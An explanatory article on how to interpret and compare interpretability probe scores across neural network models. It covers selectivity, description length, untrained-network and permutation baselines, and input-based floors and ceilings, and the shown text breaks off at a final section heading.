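# Comparing interpretability probe results across models: baselines and reliability ceilings

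## What a probe score measures and what it can be compared with

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on the internal activity of a frozen neural network to find out whether that activity carries some property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word, the latitude of a city mentioned in a sentence, or the truth of a statement. Neuroscientists use the same method and call a probe a decoding model, as He, Achterberg and colleagues note in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

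A probing experiment usually produces one number, the probe score, which researchers use to compare layers or models. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low and what it should be compared with, two questions that a reader can't answer from the score alone.

### Fitting a linear probe

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. Each layer then computes new lists from the previous ones. These numbers are the network's activations. The list for one token at one layer is a representation, a vector that stands for the input at that point in the computation. BERT-Base, a Google language model often used in probing research, has 12 layers, and each representation has 768 numbers.

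Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's representations distinguish true statements from false ones. The steps below use invented but typical numbers.

1. The researcher collects 2,000 statements, half of them true and half false.
2. Each true statement gets the label 1 and each false one the label 0. The labels come from the researcher and play no part in the network's own training.
3. The researcher runs every statement through the frozen network and stores the representation at one layer and one token, say layer 8 and the last token. This gives a table of 2,000 rows and 768 columns.
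4. The researcher puts 400 rows aside as a test set and keeps 1,600 for training.
5. A fitting routine searches for the probe weights that best reproduce the 1,600 training labels.
6. The researcher applies the finished probe to the 400 test rows. Its performance there is the held-out score.

The probe in step 5 has a simple form, which *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) applies layer by layer to Japanese-English models:

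$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the representation, $w$ holds one weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, applies $\sigma$ to the sum, and labels the statement true if the result exceeds 0.5.

The test set matters because a probe with 768 adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in the training data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) warn in *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* that a decoder may reach high accuracy on its training data even when the activity holds no information about the label. They also show that the meaning of a good score depends on the test items. A decoder trained to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog will succeed on new recordings of responses to those photographs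 almost anywhere in the visual system, even in the retina, because the two images differ in many ways. Only success on photographs of other cats and dogs supports the claim that the activity separates the two categories. Likewise, a truth probe's success on reworded training statements does not support the claim that the activity separates true statements from false ones.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy are two common measures of probe performance. Accuracy is the share of test items that the probe labels correctly, so it depends on the mix of classes. If 90% of the statements are true, a probe that always answers "true" has an accuracy of 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so the same probe scores 0.50.

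AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the probe's outputs, not on the 0.5 cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher output than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ordering. A probe can have an AUC of 1 but an accuracy of only 0.5 on balanced data if it ranks every true statement above every false one but all its outputs lie above the cut-off.

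For numerical properties such as latitude, the usual measure is R², the share of variance that the probe predicts:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the same sum for always predicting the average $\bar{y}$. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that does no better than predicting the average scores 0, and one that does worse on held-out data scores below 0. A score of 0.60 is therefore a fairly strong R² but a weak accuracy on two balanced classes.

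### Decoding and encoding

A probe score, in the usual sense of the term, measures decoding, which is how well the activations predict a named property. The question "How much does the property explain?" can refer to this or to encoding, which is how much of the variance in the activations named properties account for.

Probe accuracy and the share of variance that truth explains can differ greatly. For example, a representation might have 100 numbers, each equally often +1 and −1. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the other 99 depend on things unrelated to truth. A probe with a weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the rest has 100% accuracy. In the encoding direction, knowing only whether a statement is true lets someone predict the first number exactly but doesn't help predict the other 99. Each number has a variance of 1, so truth explains 1% of the total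 variance. If the other 99 numbers were ten times larger, truth would explain only about 0.01%, and the probe's accuracy would still be 100%.

Trained networks show the same divergence. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input. The hard property was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both without error on held-out strings. The experimenters then fitted a linear regression from each property's value $f(I)$ to the representation $\phi(I)$ just before the output, and computed the share of variance that the property explained:

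$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \phi(I_i) - W f(I_i) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \phi(I_i) \rVert^2}$$

where $W$ holds the regression weights and the representations have had their mean subtracted. In a later discussion of this experiment, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, put the easy property's share at over 50% and the hard property's at around 5%. Both properties had the same job in the network, which was to determine one output each. Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since it narrowed when the experimenters taught the hard property first. Share of variance is thus a doubtful measure of how much a property matters to a network's task.

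Decoding scores are also poorly suited to ranking properties by how strongly a model's activations reflect them. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed wav2vec2, a model of spoken language, and recovered the identity of the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. They then worked in the other direction, predicting the activations from acoustic, phonetic, syntactic, lexical and speaker-identity features, and measured how much the unexplained variance rose when they removed each group. Removing the phonetic features raised it more than removing speaker identity, even though speaker identity had the higher decoding score. In a version of the model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, although phonetic features contributed almost nothing to predicting those layers'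 activations. Shen and colleagues caution that a feature group's measured contribution also depends on its size and richness, so these encoding results do not give a clean ranking either.

He and colleagues say encoding analyses have been comparatively rare in interpretability, and recommend them for measuring how much of a layer's activity the known features leave unexplained. This unexplained share can be large, as *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found in a language model that had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many rarely active features. The full set of features reconstructed 99.7% of the variance at the last position of the sentence, while the fifteen features identified as carrying the names reconstructed 30.7%.

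### Decodable information and used information

Neither direction shows that the network relies on a property to compute its output. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* gives a biological example. A powerful decoder could classify images from recordings of the retina, because the retina holds information about the whole visual scene, but classifying images is not the retina's main purpose.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured the effect on word prediction. Probe performance did not correlate with a property's importance for the task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found the same gap between decodability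 and use in networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets, where the experimenter knows the correct nesting depth of every bracket. Depth and distance remained decodable even on sequences unlike the training data, but deleting the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour.

A successful probe's weights also don't reliably show where to intervene. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe into sparse-autoencoder features and deleted selected groups of them. When the selection also considered how features behaved on actual inputs, deleting them changed the model's answers nearly three times as often as deleting the features closest to the probe's direction.

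Decodable information does sometimes drive behaviour. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a subject-verb agreement probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model's performance rose on sentences designed to test agreement. A high score is therefore a reason to test, by intervening, whether the model uses the information. A low score is also inconclusive, because a linear probe may miss information that the network holds in a more complicated format, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out.

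### Two scores, 0.60 and 0.54

Suppose a linear probe for some numerical property reaches a held-out R² of 0.60 in model A and 0.54 in model B. A may represent the property better, but the gap could also have several other causes.

If the researchers tested A and B on different texts, or gave B shorter extracts, B's texts may have revealed less about the property. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a network to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, and probed it for a statistic it needed to weight those results. When the data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, although the network had not changed. The best score obtainable from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47.

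A difference between two models' scores may come from the probe. If A's representations have 768 numbers and B's have 4,096, the same 1,600 training examples have to determine over five times as many weights for B, and the probe may fit worse for that reason alone. A more flexible probe may instead learn the task itself. The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this with a camera, which hasn't learned image classification just because a network can be trained to label its pictures. Control tasks measure a probe's capacity to learn a task by giving it random labels that it can only memorise.

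A may have scored higher only because of which statements were in the test sample. If 0.60 and 0.54 were accuracies, each measured on a separate set of 400 statements, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.035, and two equally good probes would produce a gap of 0.06 or more about one time in twelve. With 4,000 statements per model, the standard error would be about 0.011, and chance would be an implausible explanation for the gap. Testing both models on the same statements usually makes the estimate of the difference more precise, because both probes tend to fail on the same hard statements.

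The training run may have been lucky. A network starts with random weights and is trained on data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a single model, which they call an artifact, from the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they trained 25 copies of BERT-Base that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. The training recipe is everything about a model except its seed: the architecture, the data and the training procedure. A training run is one network produced by one recipe and one seed. Refitting a probe with a new seed does not count as a new training run, because the network is the same.

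Finally, the recipes may really differ, so that networks trained like A tend to carry more linearly readable information about the property than networks trained like B. Establishing this requires several runs of each recipe, however large the test set is. A claim that a larger architecture or a new dataset improves a representation is a claim about recipes, so it needs these repeated runs. Someone who only wants to monitor one particular deployed model doesn't need them.

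### The floor, the input ceiling and the reliability ceiling

Three reference points help to separate these explanations.

The floor is the score attainable without the network, from a declared set of simple input features such as sentence length or word counts. If these features reach an R² of 0.50 on the texts behind both scores, A exceeds the floor by 0.10 and B by only 0.04.

The input ceiling is the best score attainable from the full input the network received. No representation of that input can score higher, because a network cannot extract information that its input lacks. The headroom is the difference between the floor and the input ceiling, the range in which a probe can show that the network has computed something beyond the simple features.

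The reliability ceiling is the largest agreement that imperfectly reproducible measurements can show. For A and B, it is how closely their results could match if they differed only by chance in training or sampling. It resembles the noise ceiling of neuroscience, which Kriegeskorte and Douglas define as the highest accuracy achievable given the noise in the data. Brain recordings vary each time an experimenter repeats a stimulus, but a frozen network normally gives the same activations for the same sentence. Repeated measurements (replicates) of a network must therefore come from sources such as new training runs or new samples of sentences.

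One ceiling can be high while the other is low. If a text states a property outright, the input ceiling is 1, but the reliability ceiling is low when the probe errs on different sentences after each training run. If the text gives only partial evidence, the input ceiling may be 0.50, but the reliability ceiling is close to 1 when every training run produces nearly the same predictions.

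## Baselines from control tasks and untrained networks

### Chance and the majority class

The lowest baseline for a probe is the score of the best guess that ignores the activations: an AUC of 0.5, an R² of 0, or an accuracy equal to the share of the most common class. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) describes a dataset for coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, in which 78% of the test items are labeled negative. A probe with an accuracy of 0.78 on that dataset may have learned only that most labels are negative.

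A probe that beats this baseline by more than sampling error has detected some relation between the activations and the labels. That relation may come from the network's training, the words themselves or the probe's own learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Under standard analyses of the time, some brain regions appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. In the 2025 paper's version, a simple probe on the activations of a BERT network with random weights classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance.

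### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a baseline for the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions. They used about 40,000 training sentences of annotated English, with 45 possible tags.

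The control task uses the same sentences and the same 45 tags, but Hewitt and Liang drew a tag at random for each word type, keeping common tags common, and gave it to every occurrence of that type. A word type is a distinct word, however often it occurs, so "the cat saw the dog" has five words and four word types. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence, and "the" as an adverb. Because grammar doesn't help predict these tags, the probe has to identify each word from its activations and memorise its tag. It can succeed on new sentences because most of their words also occur in the training data.

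Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks with at least one hidden layer between input and output. Their part-of-speech results include the following, in percentage points:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
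|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large perceptron scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points higher on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 removed much of that capacity and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the usual way to regularise a probe, did not help.

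Selectivity doesn't always show which probe to use. In finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the perceptron reached 92.3% and the simplest probe 89.0%, but the perceptron scored even higher on random labels, at 93.0%. Hewitt and Liang accept that a more flexible probe may still be the right choice for this task, because some information about sentence structure may be in a form that the simple probe can't extract.

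High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe reached its score by memorising a tag for each word, but it doesn't show that the network's training produced the information. Selectivity is also hard to interpret when the representations differ. Linear probes scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but their selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe with both the real and the random tags. A layer can therefore have higher selectivity because word identity is harder to read from it, even if it represents grammar no better.

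### Description length

Control tasks require the researcher to search for a probe that is both accurate and selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of reaching it. Suppose a sender has the representations and their labels, a receiver has only the representations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe reduces the number of bits needed, because a label to which it assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at 0.9.

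The receiver needs the same probe to decode the message. In the online code, the sender never transmits the probe itself. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any probe, and both sides train identical probes on it. They use the resulting probe to code the second block, retrain on both blocks, and continue until the receiver has every label. The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

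Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_1, \dots, t_S$ are the positions at which the blocks end, and $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. The first term is the code length of the first block, and each term of the sum is the code length of one later block. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, roughly doubling each time.

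An invented example shows why a probe that needs a lot of data gets a long code. Suppose we split 10,000 true/false labels into blocks that end at 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The first block always takes 100 bits. If the probe assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on only 100 examples and stays there, the remaining 9,900 labels take about 1,505 bits, for a total of 1,605. With a second set of representations, the probe still assigns the correct label 0.5 after 100 examples, 0.6 after 1,000, and 0.9 only after all 10,000. The second block then takes 900 bits and the third about 6,633, for a total of 7,633. The two fully trained probes may be equally accurate, but the second set of representations needs almost five times as many bits.

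Voita and Titov applied this to the ELMo part-of-speech task with a large perceptron as the probe. On ELMo's word embeddings, the layer below the contextual ones, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%). As expected, the random tags needed a longer code (302 kilobits) than the real ones (173 kilobits). Accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The order of the two contextual layers also changed between refits of the probe when they were ranked by accuracy, but not when they were ranked by codelength.

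Codelength and selectivity nevertheless rank these layers differently. The real tags take 96 kilobits to encode with the first contextual layer and 115 with the second, so the first layer makes parts of speech easier to learn. Subtracting these figures from the codelengths of the random tags, 515 and 717 kilobits, puts the second layer ahead, as selectivity did. The subtraction causes the difference because it raises a layer's score for making words hard to memorise. The codelength of the real labels is the clearer figure for comparing models, as long as both models get the same labels, block boundaries and probe design.

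### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to restricting the probe at all. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about a label $T$ that comes from knowing the representation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

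$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before observing $R$, $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average loss of an actual probe $q$. No probe can do better than the ideal predictor, so every probe underestimates the information, and the best-performing probe underestimates it least. On this view, deliberately using a weak probe only makes the estimate less accurate.

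They also object to the control task itself. Its best solution is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language includes memorising facts about words. Random tags also remove ambiguity. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has a single tag in the control task.

BERT almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its activations. Under this definition, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out, the activations then hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to any network that keeps sentences distinct, including an untrained one. Mutual information therefore can't rank one model above another when both receive the same text.

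Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate. An encrypted document holds the same information about its topic as the readable version, but only to someone who can break the code. They use a measure of usable information, which fixes in advance the family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ that may read the representation:

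$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

The first expression is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve when predicting the label $Y$. If the family contains every possible function, the second expression is ordinary mutual information. If the family contains only linear probes, the second expression measures how much a linear readout can extract, and computation inside the network can increase that amount.

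This answers the main objection, since the limit on the probe becomes part of the quantity being measured. Pimentel and colleagues leave room for this answer by acknowledging that researchers who prefer simple probes may be interested in how easily information can be extracted, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Their experiments also show that the probe's limits are hard to avoid. With the strongest perceptrons they could train, BERT beat fixed word vectors at predicting parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and in several others it did slightly worse. In their setting, true mutual information can't be lower for BERT than for fixed vectors, and they attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning from limited data.

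A claim that A represents a property better than B should therefore name the probe family. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, recommend comparing representations across a range of probe complexities and trusting differences that persist. They also warn against comparing representations of different sizes, because a smaller one may reach its best accuracy with a simpler probe and so look better than it is.

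### Untrained networks

Restricting the probe does not show whether the trained network contributed anything. Researchers usually test this by running the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls for choosing a probe. An untrained network is a different kind of control because its activations still depend systematically on the text.

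*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The experimenters trained linear probes on every layer of BERT, then reinitialised all of the network's weights 100 times and repeated the probing on each untrained copy. The test statistic $T$ was the probe's accuracy. With $B$ untrained copies, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

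The p-value is the number of untrained copies that score at least as well as the trained network, plus one, divided by the total number of untrained copies, plus one. Adding one to both counts keeps the false-positive rate at its stated level for any number of copies, which matters when each copy takes a lot of compute. If no copy scores as well as the trained network, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, with 100 copies and 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20.

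For sentiment, the experimenters averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. With these sentences and this probe, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the untrained copies. The gap between the trained and untrained networks grew towards the later layers, so training may still have added something.

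The experimenters probed individual words in 500 sentences for part of speech. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, the only ones where it was significantly higher than in the untrained copies. The early and late layers still held part-of-speech information, but the same probe could extract about as much from an untrained network.

### Why an untrained network can score well

A network with random weights still retains information about its input. An untrained BERT assigns each word piece an arbitrary vector, which is the same each time the word piece occurs. Random layers mix and distort these vectors but seldom make different words indistinguishable, so a probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with negative reviews, or that the vector for "the" goes with articles. Averaging over a sentence gives the probe something close to a random encoding of the word counts, which is often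 enough to guess sentiment.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 probing datasets and found that many test items also appear in the training data with a single label, so a probe can get them right by memorizing the label. By their count, this applies to 97% of the test items in one widely used part-of-speech dataset and 3% in a dataset about relations between nouns.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the test items that a probe could solve by lookup, then tested probes on trained and untrained versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. On a task that divides sentences into phrases, the accuracy of a perceptron probe fell by about 10% of its original value with trained BERT and by about 32% with the untrained version. The untrained networks lost more in 11 of the 17 datasets. In most of the others the difference was negligible, and several of those had few items to remove. Ray Choudhury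 and Kalra conclude that a simple probe can separate trained from untrained networks without measuring description length, once memorisation no longer helps on the test set.

Description length separates trained from random layers on the original data. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights above them. Part-of-speech accuracy on the first contextual layer was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones. The online code for the labels was 192 kilobits with trained weights and 294 with random ones, about 50% longer. With the word embeddings alone, it was 462 kilobits. Even random layers helped, because they mix in information from neighbouring words.

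Reinitialising the whole network tests whether training contributed to the probe's score, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers above them tests whether training those layers contributed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used the second baseline when probing Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers scored higher than the random ones, with a clear gap by the end of the network, but the embeddings alone gave most of that score.

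The paper also lists partly trained checkpoints and random rotations of a layer's activations as possible baselines. Rotations aren't useful for testing an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate along with the activations, leaving its best score unchanged. They are better suited to testing methods that depend on individual neurons.

### Shuffled labels and the choice of the best layer

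Probing every layer and reporting only the best result raises the risk of a false positive. With twelve independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 46%. For a network, the probability is lower because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it is hard to calculate directly.

Permutation tests solve this by repeating the whole search on shuffled labels. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) used one on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. The main dataset had 45 pairs of statements, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". At each layer, Vicidomini subtracted the activations for the false statement from those for the true one and found the direction along which these differences were largest. A held-out statement's truth score was its position along this direction. This method is simpler than a trained probe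 because no optimisation sets the weights.

The test works as follows.

1. For each pair, swap the labels "true" and "false" at random, or leave them as they are.
2. Run the complete analysis again at every layer, including the evaluation on held-out pairs.
3. Record the highest AUC that any layer reaches.
4. Repeat the first three steps 200 times.

On the real labels, the best layer had an AUC of 0.938. On the shuffled labels, the best layer averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. No shuffle reached 0.938, so the p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. The shuffled scores for a single layer fixed in advance would centre near 0.5. Choosing the best of 29 layers raised the average to 0.588 without any real signal. A best-layer AUC of 0.65 would therefore not have been significant on this dataset.

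These thresholds don't carry over to other studies, because they depend on the number of pairs and on how the activations are read. Vicidomini also tested 250 pairs from two larger and more varied collections and got an AUC of only 0.638, again with a p-value of 0.005. That AUC would have fallen below the 95th percentile for the 45 pairs, but the threshold drops with more pairs because shuffled labels produce smaller chance deviations. Swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of its difference but leaves Vicidomini's direction unchanged, so the labels determine only which end of the direction counts as true. A trained probe fits all its weights to the labels, so it needs its own permutation test.

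Control tasks are easy to confuse with permutation tests, which shuffle the labels. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a random label that stays the same in the training and test sentences, so a probe can learn it, and a high score measures how well the probe memorizes. In a permutation test, the labels have no stable relation to the text, so a probe can't learn anything that helps on held-out items and can score high only by luck.

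The permutation test rules out luck and the choice of layer as explanations for the score, but an untrained network might still score just as well. Vicidomini ended every statement with a full stop and read the activations there, which prevents a probe from scoring above chance using the last word alone. The final token is then identical in both statements of a pair, so the AUC at the embedding layer is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the last word differs, and the AUC at the embedding layer averaged 0.534 across six models. Randomly initialized layers could still carry some trace of the earlier words to the full stop, and only a run on untrained networks would measure how much that raises the score.

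### Comparing models whose untrained versions differ

Each model in a comparison needs its own baselines. A permutation test on a 12-layer network gives the wrong threshold for a 48-layer one, because the best of 48 layers is more likely to score high by chance. Scores from untrained networks also vary with architecture and can depend on the number of activations, how the model splits text into tokens, and depth. In Pythia with random weights, for example, scores fall from 0.45 to 0.38 across the layers.

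Suppose models A and B, which had R² scores of 0.60 and 0.54 in the previous section, also have untrained versions that score differently on the same texts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Average of untrained copies | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The property is easier to read from A, but training added more to B. The first row is the relevant one for choosing a model to monitor with a linear probe, because the probe can use the information whether it comes from training or from the architecture. A claim that training teaches B more about the property than it teaches A should rest on the last row. It also needs several trained networks per model, since the table compares many untrained copies with a single training run.

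Significance levels can't replace these differences. A p-value of 0.01 for A and 0.08 for B doesn't show that A gained more from training, because the difference between the two gains may be due to chance. Effect sizes measured in standard deviations of the untrained copies can also mislead. A gain of 0.06 is three standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.02 and six if it is 0.01, though training added the same amount in both cases.

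The subtraction in the last row has a weakness of its own, which Hewitt and colleagues describe for baselines in general. A trained network may lose some of the information in the baseline while gaining information that the baseline lacks. If the loss and the gain are equal, the difference is zero and hides both. Their conditional probing gives one probe the baseline and the representation together, gives a second probe the baseline and a row of zeros, and takes the difference:

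$$\text{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Here $B$ is the baseline representation and $\phi(X)$ is the representation under study. Because the first probe also receives $B$, the network's score isn't lowered for dropping information that $B$ already contains.

They tried this on ELMo, using its word embeddings as the baseline. Plain subtraction gave the first contextual layer 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information and the second 0.16, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer stayed ahead, but half of its lead under subtraction had come from information about the words themselves that the second layer had partly lost. The same procedure would work with an untrained copy of the network as the baseline, but the result would depend on the copy's random weights, so researchers would need to repeat it with several copies.

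How large the gains of 0.15 and 0.24 are in relative terms depends on how much each model could have improved. If the highest possible R² on these texts is 0.62, training closed 88% of the gap between A's untrained score and that limit, and 75% of the gap for B. If the limit is 0.95, the figures are 30% for A and 37% for B, so B has the larger relative gain. Untrained networks can't be used to find this limit, which has to be determined from the texts themselves.

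## Baselines and ceilings computed from the model's input

In an October 2026 preprint, independent researcher Garg proposed a way to calculate the floor and the input ceiling. Neither depends on the network, so researchers can calculate both before training any probe.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom as conditional variances

Let $T$ be the target, the property that the probe should predict. Let $I$ be the full input, $O$ the restricted part of it that the researcher declares, and $X$ everything else in it. Under squared error, the best prediction of $T$ from $O$ is the average of $T$ over all cases with the same $O$. The error that remains is the variance of $T$ among those cases, the conditional variance $\operatorname{Var}(T \mid O)$. The same holds for any other information $S$, so the best R² attainable from $S$ is

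$$\rho_S^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid S)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

Garg defines the floor as $\rho_O^2$, the input ceiling as $\rho_I^2$, and the headroom $\Delta$ as the ceiling minus the floor.

Suppose each text is a school report and $T$ is the pupil's total mark in three exams. The three marks are independent, with variances of 5, 3 and 2, so the total variance is 10. The heading gives the first mark, the body gives the second, and the report omits the third. The heading alone leaves a variance of 3 + 2 = 5 unexplained, so the floor is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. The whole report leaves a variance of 2 unexplained, so the ceiling is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 and the headroom is 0.3.

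The normalised score places a probe's $R_H^2$ between these two points:

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

A probe with an R² of 0.6 on the school reports recovers a third of the headroom. A probe can also score below the floor. If a network keeps the second mark but discards the first, the best probe reaches 0.3 and $U_H$ is −0.67, even though the network holds information that the heading lacks. Therefore, only a score above the floor is evidence that the activations carry anything beyond $O$, but a score below it doesn't rule that out.

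Two models that receive the same texts have the same floor and ceiling, so normalising their scores changes how large the gap looks but not which score is higher. If models A and B score 0.60 and 0.54 and the floor is 0.50, a ceiling of 0.62 puts A at 83% of the range from floor to ceiling and B at 33%. With a ceiling of 0.95, the figures are 22% and 9%. The order can change only when the inputs differ, for instance because B receives shorter extracts.

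### Why activations cannot beat the input ceiling

By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a variable can increase its mutual information (MI) with another. If $\Phi$ is the network's computation, then $\mathrm{MI}(T; \Phi(I)) \leq \mathrm{MI}(T; I)$. Deriving the version for R² takes three steps.

1. A frozen network computes its activations $H = \Phi(I)$ from the input, and a probe $h$ computes its prediction from $H$. The prediction $h(\Phi(I))$ is therefore a function of $I$.
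2. Of all functions of $I$, the conditional average $\mathbb{E}[T \mid I]$ has the smallest mean squared error, which is $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid I)]$. The probe's error can't be smaller.
3. Dividing both errors by $\operatorname{Var}(T)$ and subtracting from 1 gives $R_H^2 \leq \rho_I^2$.

The argument covers every probe and every architecture, trained or untrained. Knowledge stored in the network's weights can't raise the ceiling, because the ceiling already assumes the best possible use of the input. For example, an unambiguous city name such as "Paris" determines a latitude without stating it, so the ceiling for predicting latitude from such names is 1. The bound applies to expected performance, so a probe can exceed it by luck on a small test set. The bound also fails if the activity depends on anything outside $I$. Garg applied the method to recordings from a monkey's brain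 and notes that the ceiling was not an upper bound there, because the monkey's neural activity is not a function of the measured variables.

Pimentel and colleagues had already built on the inequality by defining the gain as the information in a representation minus the information in a reduced version of it, such as the identity of the word alone. For labelling grammatical relations between words, they estimated that BERT held at most 12% more information than the word-only version. But BERT keeps different sentences distinct, so the true gain depends only on how much the context helps with the task. They concluded that such comparisons reveal more about the task than about the representation. In Garg's terms, the gain is the headroom, measured in bits, and we still need a probe score to estimate how much of it a network has made readable.

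### Estimating the two reference points

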